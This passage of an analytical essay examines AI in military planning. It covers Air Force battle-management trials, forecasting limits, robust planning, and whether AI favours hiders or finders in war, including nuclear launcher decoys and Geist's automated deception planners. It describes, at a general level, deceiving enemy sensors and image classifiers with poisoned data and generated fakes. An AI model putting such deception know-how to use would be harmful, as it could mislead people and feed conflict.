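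| DASH 2, July 2025 | Recommendations in under ten seconds, with 30 times as many options | Errors about as common as people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plans up to 90% faster | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | One crew finished five or six tasks in the time of one | No figures in the first reports |

The DASH 1 figure comes from Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory, quoted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. According to ExecutiveGov, crews first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Practice may also explain some of the MASH crew's improvement, since the crew's officer, in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), was comparing its speed with that of a week earlier.

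In the U.S. Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, software had to choose the best available weapon for each target. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force estimated that a single correction would have raised this above 90%. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the tools sometimes failed to recognise a message.

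Major General Robert Claude gave a less favorable account in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The AI wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff wrote three in about 16 minutes, but not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. His account is consistent with the official figures if the human plans failed about as often as the AI's.

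Subtle errors matter because someone has to spend time finding them. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than his staff needed to write three. But if 70% of the plans are valid and he stops at the first valid one, he will need only about three minutes on average. That still saves a lot of time, provided he can recognise a bad plan.

The most striking result comes from DASH 3, in which the tools wrote whole courses of action. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that only 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. But she compares people with the best of several tools rather than a typical one, and doesn't explain who judged the plans or by what standard. The simulation also couldn't fully include the effects of weather, so staff had to add them by hand.

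Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, listed more reservations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled ship, and put them under severe time pressure. People and machines received the same briefing of roughly 20 pages, but the people forgot parts of it. The winning tool's developers had cleaned up all the data beforehand. Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that an army can carry out.

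The result shows that a well-prepared machine can outdo people under pressure at combining many unfamiliar facts, which is a real advantage in war, where unfamiliar problems and time pressure are common. But the facts in the briefing were reliable, and none of these accounts mentions an enemy who fed the planners false reports, so the trial did not test Tangredi's worry about false data. The Air Force's next trials may come closer, since Ohlund says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that they will present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

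### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tournaments test AI on the real world, without a simulator or a fixed set of rules. Entrants give probabilities for events such as elections, ceasefires and price changes, and the organisers wait to see what happens.

In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most of the human entrants. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would get 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. The institute extrapolated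 that the models would catch up around the end of 2026.

These results are evidence against the idea that a system trained on the past is helpless when something new happens. But tournament organisers write the questions for entrants, while an intelligence staff has to work out what to ask. In 1973 the Israelis could have asked how likely Egypt was to cross the Suez Canal within a week. In other cases, such as the commander whose map lacks a third pass, nobody thinks of the right question. Tournament entrants also don't usually have to deal with false news planted to mislead them. Organisers could study the effect of deception by adding planted reports to the news they give some entrants.

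### How far ahead any mind can see

Some limits on forecasting would apply to a superintelligence as well. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors of measurement grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose a forecaster needs to know a storm's position to within 100 kilometres. He can measure it to within one kilometre today, and the error doubles every day. If *e* is the error today, *E* the largest error he can accept and *d* the time an error takes to double, his forecast will be useful for

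*T* = *d* × log₂(*E* / *e*).

With these numbers, *T* is about 6.6 days. Measuring the storm's position to within one metre, a thousand times more precisely, would gain him only about ten more days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measuring it to within a millimetre would gain him another ten. The formula already assumes that he understands the weather perfectly, so being more intelligent would help him only if it gave him better measurements.

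The same arithmetic limits what a deceiver can achieve by adding small errors. Making the forecaster's first measurement eight times worse shortens the forecast by only three days. The deceiver achieves much more if he can make the forecaster track the wrong storm.

Nobody has measured how fast errors double in a war, and the rate surely differs from one question to another. The outcome of a skirmish may depend on whether one soldier looks up, but the amount of food 50,000 soldiers need next month is easy to forecast, whatever happens in the skirmish. A strategist can therefore look for quantities that stay predictable. Most human forecasts are probably also much less accurate than the available information allows, so AI could improve on them before it reaches any limit set by the growth of errors.

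An opponent who randomises properly limits how well anyone can predict his choice, even moments before he makes it. Better measurements don't remove that limit unless they reveal the choice after he has made it.

### Planning without a long forecast

A strategist may not need to see far ahead. Obscuro, the fog-of-war chess program, chooses a move, observes what it can of the result and recalculates, without predicting the course of the game. If the forecaster in the storm example takes a new measurement every day, his error never grows beyond two kilometres, and he can track the storm indefinitely with his original instruments.

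Speed helps for the same reason. If errors double daily, a staff that takes two days to plan will act on information whose errors have quadrupled. If a system plans in an hour, the errors grow by only about 3%. The speeds measured in the DASH trials therefore have some strategic value, although troops and fuel take as long to move as before.

A planner can also choose a *robust* plan, which works acceptably in many possible futures instead of very well in one. Suppose a commander must place his reserves before he knows which of three towns the enemy will attack. The table gives his chance of holding the town the enemy attacks.

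| Where he puts the reserves | Attack in the north | Attack in the centre | Attack in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the northern town | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| At a central crossroads | 65% | 70% | 65% |

If he thinks there is an 80% chance of an attack in the north and a 10% chance of each of the others, he should put his reserves in the northern town. He then expects to hold out 77% of the time, compared with about 66% from the crossroads. But if the enemy has planted that belief and attacks in the south, his chance of holding out falls to 10%, when it would have been 65% from the crossroads.

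The commander doesn't need a precise forecast to choose between the northern town and the crossroads. If attacks on the centre and the south are equally likely, the northern town is the better place only when the chance of an attack there is above about 63%. A deceiver gains nothing by moving the commander's estimate of that chance from 20% to 50%, because the commander will stay at the crossroads either way.

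Probing the enemy can improve the decision further. If all three attacks seem equally likely, keeping his reserves at the crossroads gives the commander a 67% chance. If a patrol could reliably tell him whether the attack was coming in the north, he could move his reserves north if it was and keep them at the crossroads if it wasn't, raising his chance to 75%. The enemy may try to fool the patrol too, for example with dummy tanks. Those can't shoot back, so a small attack is often a better probe than a patrol that only looks.

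AI should be good at this kind of planning, because it can compare thousands of plans against thousands of possible enemy actions. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling, jamming and other support. He says machines can work out all of these routes in advance, so that commanders can keep their options open.

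Robust planning also has limits. The table can only include attacks that someone has thought of, although reserves at a crossroads may be able to reach a fourth town that nobody expected the enemy to attack. Keeping options open uses time and troops, and some decisions, such as landing an army on a beach, are hard to reverse. Quick correction depends on battlefield reports. A system that replans every hour will react to every false report, so an enemy who learns how it reacts could keep the system's forces marching back and forth.

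## Hiding against finding when both sides have AI

False reports can keep an army marching back and forth only if they are convincing and the army has no time to check them. AI can help the side that hides by forging pictures and faking radio traffic, and it can help the side that searches by sorting real targets from false ones. AI's effect on strategic power depends partly on which side it helps more.

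### What deception achieved before AI

Barton Whaley's study of battles from 1914 to the late 1960s is the best-known attempt to measure what deception achieves. Whaley found that attackers who surprised the defender generally lost far fewer men relative to the enemy than attackers who did not, and that deception was one of the most dependable ways to create surprise.

These results probably overstate how much deception helps. An army with time to plan an elaborate trick has usually also had time to train and stockpile ammunition. Historians are also more likely to hear about a trick that worked than about a dummy camp the enemy never noticed. All these battles took place before armies had cheap drones or could buy satellite pictures.

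Whaley also observed that armies practised deception too rarely and erratically for it to gain a firm place in their doctrine. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) quotes him, along with a U.S. Army manual that calls deception "almost always worth the costs". If the manual is right, commanders have passed up an easy advantage for a century. War on the Rocks attributes their reluctance to haphazard planning and to the danger that the enemy will see through a deception, which is worse than not attempting one. Commanders who know this will mostly try deception when conditions favour it, so an attempt in average conditions would probably do worse than the recorded ones.

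Conditions for deception were unusually good for the Allies before D-Day. The British controlled nearly every German spy in Britain. The most useful was a Spaniard, Juan Pujol, code-named Garbo, who invented a network of more than twenty helpers and reported their sightings to Germany. German aircraft could seldom photograph southern England, and the British read enough German radio traffic to know which of their lies the Germans believed. On 9 June 1944, Garbo reported that the Normandy landing three days earlier was a diversion and that the main attack would come at Calais. The Germans kept strong forces near Calais for weeks.

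A more capable German staff might have noticed that Garbo's best reports tended to arrive too late to be useful, but it would still have had few independent sources to compare them with. The deception also served only to delay German reinforcements, and the Allies still needed about seven weeks of hard fighting to break out of Normandy.

### Deception in Ukraine

Drones and satellites now watch the front in Ukraine almost constantly, yet both sides still deceive each other. In December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines near the village of Lyptsi. The speakers played recordings of Ukrainian voices to make the Russians think soldiers were there. Dozens of robotic vehicles then attacked elsewhere, clearing mines and firing machine guns while drones covered them. According to Ryan and Singer, they took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the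 front line. It is hard to know how much the loudspeakers helped, since the Russians had never faced an attack of this kind.

Ukraine's invasion of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 is better evidence that a large operation can still achieve surprise. Ryan and Singer report that Ukraine had encouraged the Russians and its own allies to think it was too weak for a major offensive. Like the Allies in 1944, the Ukrainians reinforced a belief that the enemy already held. The surprise won them territory quickly, but Russia had retaken nearly all of it by the following spring.

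On most nights Russia sends dozens of decoy drones to overload Ukraine's air defences and confuse the people choosing targets. These decoys have a much easier task than Garbo did, because a decoy that draws one missile is useful even if the defenders recognise it a second later.

Small Wars Journal's *Train to Lie* (2026) argues that hiding is no longer enough now that drones and sensors have spread, and that the U.S. Army should train even small units to deceive. This seems right for an army that can't hide its vehicles, because it may still be able to mislead the enemy about their purpose. In the winter of 2021–22, commercial satellites photographed the Russian army gathering around Ukraine, and the American government warned publicly of an invasion. Several European governments still didn't expect one, because they misjudged what Vladimir Putin would do with the troops.

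### Geist's fog-of-war machines

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks AI will help the hider more than the finder. He and Marjory Blumenthal introduced the idea of a *fog-of-war machine* in War on the Rocks in 2019, and Geist developed it in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Such a machine is an automated deception planner that floods an enemy's sensors and analysts with false signals.

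A deception system might include a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One network generates fakes, such as the radar echoes of a missile launcher, and the other tries to tell them from real examples. Each improves in response to the other's results. The same technique produced early deepfakes, realistic pictures of people who don't exist. It also produced a picture that looks like a cluttered room at first glance but contains nothing anyone can identify. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that an army could combine decoys, real vehicles and radio signals into a similarly confusing scene that neither human analysts nor AI could interpret.

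Software that detects fakes may not help the finder much. It looks for small statistical differences between fake and real signals, so its developers need examples they know are real. War on the Rocks points out that an army can deny them such examples by adding the typical flaws of a fake to its real radio traffic.

Insight Turkey's review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty* lists other parts of the machine, including poisoned data and physical objects that image classifiers misidentify. Geist wants these parts to create situations that the enemy could reasonably interpret in several ways, with no quick way to confirm or rule out any of them. He calls this "engineered multistability", which in military doctrine is ambiguity-increasing deception.

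Some decoys may not need to be physical. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes how someone could generate pictures of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, instead of building dummies. Image generators often give military vehicles the wrong number of axles, but they make fewer such errors when they are made to follow the outlines of a real picture. The generated images could fool an analyst who searches social media, but not one who has satellite photos of the field where the launcher is supposed to be.

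### Why more sensors may not be enough

Geist gives two reasons why more data won't lift the fog of war. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains them for readers without a background in computer science.

One problem is that sensor data may be false. If one sensor detects a launcher in a forest and another detects nothing, an analyst needs a theory about which one to trust. More sensors won't necessarily provide one, because their reports may be false too. In an ordinary war, an army can partly solve this problem by bombing the suspected launcher, photographing the wreckage and learning from its mistakes. An attacker who plans to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear missiles in a single surprise attack can't test his theory this way first.

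Geist's other reason is the amount of calculation required. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 identical lorries twice, an hour apart. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match the lorries in one picture with those in the other. A computer can still find the most plausible match quickly, using a method that doesn't require trying them all. Nobody has found a method that is always fast for three or more pictures. Problems of this kind are *NP-hard*, and most computer scientists think no algorithm can solve every large case quickly.

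Lin adds that the mathematical result concerns the hardest cases, and that the cases that arise in war may be easier. An approximate answer may also need far less computing than the best one. It can be guaranteed to be, for example, at least half as good as the best possible answer, but the guarantee fails if the designers' assumptions about the problem are wrong. An approximate answer could be good enough for an army that wants to reduce enemy shelling, but not for an attacker who must find every nuclear launcher.

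The amount of calculation needed is therefore mostly a handicap that better algorithms and faster computers can reduce, but missing information can impose a hard limit. Suppose a real launcher and nine decoys drive into a tunnel and come out one at a time in random order. If no sensor can tell them apart, even a superintelligence has only a one in ten chance of picking the real one.

The hider has a further advantage because he knows his own equipment. He can photograph his launchers with every sensor he owns, try various camouflage and decoys, and keep whatever works best in simulated attacks. The finder has to guess which countermeasures he will meet. Lin gives historical examples of hiders and attackers adapting in this way. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew lower, jammed the radar and dropped clouds of metal strips. When defences threatened ballistic missiles, the missiles'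 owners added warheads and decoys.

But a hider doesn't always know what gives him away. During the Cold War, the U.S. Navy tracked noisy Soviet submarines with networks of underwater microphones. The Soviet Union learned how easily the Americans could hear its submarines in part from John Walker, an American sailor who sold it secrets from the late 1960s to 1985. AI could give a finder a similar advantage by discovering a faint signature that the hider had never thought to test for.

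### The case for the finder

The 1991 Gulf War encouraged military leaders' long-held hope for a battlefield where nothing can hide, but it also gave them reason to doubt it. In 1996 the U.S. Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Yet during the war, American and allied aircraft had hunted the mobile launchers from which Iraq was firing Scud missiles, and a survey the Air Force commissioned afterward found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed even one.

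Lin quotes several analysts who think AI will change this. Rose Gottemoeller worries that sensors everywhere, and AI that analyses their data, will let enemies reliably detect mobile missiles and submarines. Paul Bracken expects deep learning to combine data from many kinds of sensor into a picture that none could provide alone. James Johnson argues that AI could make the hunt for mobile missiles faster, cheaper and more effective.

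AI could also help the finder by studying launcher crews' habits. Crews have to refuel and sleep, and they may prefer certain roads. Michael Klare and Xiaodong Liang, also cited by Lin, suggest that AI could combine better surveillance with knowledge of the routines that determine where launchers go. This is probably the finder's best opportunity, because people are bad at acting randomly and a crew may repeat its habits for years. A hider could respond by having a computer choose routes at random, but some constraints, such as the need for strong bridges, would remain.

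The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* says that AI is better and much faster than people at finding things in a cluttered scene, but can also be easy to fool. The paper therefore concludes that AI's main use in war, at least for some years, will be to help each side both find and fool the other.

There is little direct evidence on whether software or people are better at recognising deception on a battlefield. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes an experiment in which the side playing the enemy attempted nine feints. An experimental program called RAID recognised four and a human staff recognised three, a difference far too small to show which is better. Both sides could see all the forces, so the experiment didn't test hidden units or decoys, and the software is much older than today's AI. A larger experiment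 with hidden forces and current systems would be very useful.

China's military newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has warned that officers may come to depend on AI too much (Defense One, 2025). It proposed adding deception to simulated battles so that officers could practise recognising and overruling bad advice from AI.

### Can an attacker find fifty launchers?

The dispute matters most for nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. Nuclear states put missiles on lorries and submarines so that some would survive a surprise attack. If AI could find them all, an attacker might hope to destroy them and escape retaliation. Geist thinks the attacker would never be sure enough of success to try.

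Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker finds each with probability *p*, independently of the others, and destroys every one he finds. His chance of destroying all 50 is *p*⁵⁰. If *p* is 90%, that chance is only about 0.5%, and he misses five launchers on average. At 99% the chance rises to about 61%, and at 99.9% to about 95%.

These figures give some support to both sides. A search that is excellent by ordinary military standards is almost certain to miss something that can retaliate. But a relatively small improvement, from 90% to 99%, turns an attack that would almost certainly fail into one that would probably succeed. A reckless government might accept the remaining risk, so deterrence takes more than keeping an attacker uncertain of success.

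Now suppose the country adds 450 decoys and the attacker mistakes a tenth of them for launchers. If he finds 99% of the real launchers, he has about 95 targets, 45 of them decoys. At one missile per target, he needs nearly twice as many missiles as before. If he has only 60 and can't tell which targets are real, he will destroy about 31 launchers on average and leave 19.

The attacker could tell his software to be stricter, but it would then reject more real launchers. Suppose the software scores each object by how much it resembles a launcher, and that the scores of launchers and decoys follow bell curves of the same width. The attacker chooses the score above which he treats an object as a target. With the software's ability to tell them apart fixed by the previous example, he faces these choices:

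| Launchers he finds | Decoys he mistakes for launchers | False targets | Chance of finding all 50 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | About 5 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 10% | 45 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 30% | About 136 | 95% |

To be 95% sure of finding every launcher, the attacker must therefore fire at about 186 objects. Even imperfect decoys work if they look enough like launchers that he can't risk ignoring them all.

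Launchers also move. A missile may take half an hour to arrive, and in that time a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could get anywhere within 20 kilometres of where the attacker last saw it, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would rule out most of that area, but the attacker would still have to follow the launcher or predict its route.

The calculation favours the defender by assuming that the attacker's chance of finding each launcher is independent of whether he finds the others. If the launchers all use the same camouflage, he may find either all of them or none. If his method has a 90% chance of working against the whole group, his chance of complete success is 90%, not 0.5%. A country that depends on hiding should therefore vary its methods of concealment, and may want to keep some missiles at sea.

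Missile defence could also make up for an imperfect search. Suppose each launcher carries one missile, the attacker finds 99% of the launchers, and his defences stop half of the missiles that survive. The defences raise his chance of escaping retaliation from 61% to about 78%.

### How many decoys to show

The kind of deception matters as much as its quality, because convincing decoys can encourage an attack. Suppose the attacker knows that there are 50 launchers and sees exactly 50 convincing objects, ten of which are decoys. He may attack, thinking he has found them all. The ten launchers he missed would then retaliate, and both countries would suffer a nuclear war.

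A country that wants to prevent an attack should instead show 95 or 200 possible launchers, so that the attacker knows he can't be sure. An army that wants to lure its enemy into a trap may want him to feel certain. Geist's argument about deterrence depends on states using fog-of-war machines to spread doubt, and on the attacker's AI accurately reporting its uncertainty. A system that gave its commanders a single map and presented it as certain could be very dangerous even if the map was nearly right.

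### What RAND found, and what decoys cost

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) examined hiding and finding as one of four military contests. It recommended that the U.S. military look for ways to use AI with large numbers of weapons and with deception. Geist co-wrote the report, so it isn't an independent test of his thesis.

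ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises the report's argument that the fog of war may get thicker even when AI combines data from satellites, radar and intercepted signals. The hider's software could coordinate physical and electronic decoys, move troops when no satellite is overhead, and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion. It would aim to maximise confusion on a limited budget, and could keep revising the plan throughout a campaign. Past deceptions often depended on a few talented amateurs, so automation that is merely competent might make deception much more common.

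The budget matters because decoys help only if they waste more of the enemy's resources than they use. If a decoy has a probability *q* of drawing a missile that costs *m*, the enemy wastes *qm* on it on average. A decoy with a one in ten chance of drawing a $2 million missile is worth building if it costs less than $200,000, even before counting the real launchers it may save. Ryan and Singer expect 3D printing to make dummy equipment and radio emitters cheaper to produce close to the front.

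Cheap drones make the comparison much less favourable to the hider. If the enemy can attack with a $6,000 drone like the Hornet, a decoy with the same chance of drawing fire has to cost less than $600. The enemy could also send a drone to inspect a suspected launcher before using an expensive missile. Cheap robots can therefore help both sides, and the balance will probably vary with the kind of target.

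Decoys can also add to the value of real weapons. ScienceBlog describes a battle from RAND's report between 300 advanced fighter jets and 950 cheaper drones. Each jet is nine times as effective as a drone. RAND used a model from the First World War, Lanchester's square law, in which a side's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers:

- The jets have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000.
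- The drones have a strength of 1 × 950² = 902,500, so they win.

In this model, 900 drones would exactly match the jets. If decoys draw half of the jets' shots, the jets' advantage in quality falls from 9 to 4.5, and about 640 drones are enough to win. The decoys therefore replace about 260 armed drones. If they cost less than those drones, the weaker side has gained strategic power from deception.

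The model leaves out terrain, surprise and retreat, and assumes that every aircraft can fight every enemy aircraft. It is useful here mainly because it shows that even brief, partial deception can change a battle.

### Who needs certainty?

Fog limits a side most when its plan depends on finding every target. An army may win a campaign by destroying 90% of an enemy's supply lorries, but a government that destroys 90% of an enemy's nuclear launchers may still lose its cities to the rest. AI planners might find more launchers than human planners would, but if the defender's decoys and random movements deny them the information they need, the attacker still has to accept the risk or call off the attack.

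Geist's argument gives a good reason to doubt that better sensors and analysis would end nuclear deterrence by themselves. It doesn't prove that deterrence would survive superintelligence, because it only concerns the limits on finding weapons. An attacker might instead cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or persuade an enemy leader not to give it, and a very capable AI could look for such alternatives.

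An AI system that plans deceptions doesn't need the same certainty. Russia doesn't need every decoy drone to fool Ukraine's air defences, and a country with 450 dummy launchers can still benefit from them if the enemy recognises most of them. The uncertainty that makes a disarming attack too risky for one side therefore gives the other side power, and a more capable AI may create that uncertainty more cheaply. Insight Turkey quotes Geist's conclusion that states will have to seek security by "impairing their adversaries' situational awareness".

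Hiding can weaken deterrence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that a deterrent threat must be clear and credible, and that the enemy must also believe he will be safe if he complies. A country that hides everything makes both the threat and the assurance harder to communicate. She expects AI to help deterrence in some situations and harm it in others, because better information can also keep governments from misjudging each other.

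Geist and Blumenthal likewise warned that governments might no longer be able to tell whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They also warned that a government that knew it couldn't see what its enemy was hiding would probably feel insecure. An enemy that sees 95 possible launchers may conclude that all 95 are real and build more of its own.

Governments can reduce this danger by revealing how many weapons they have while hiding where those weapons are. Similarly, under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union declared how many launchers they had and let inspectors check, but Soviet mobile missiles could still leave their bases and disperse.
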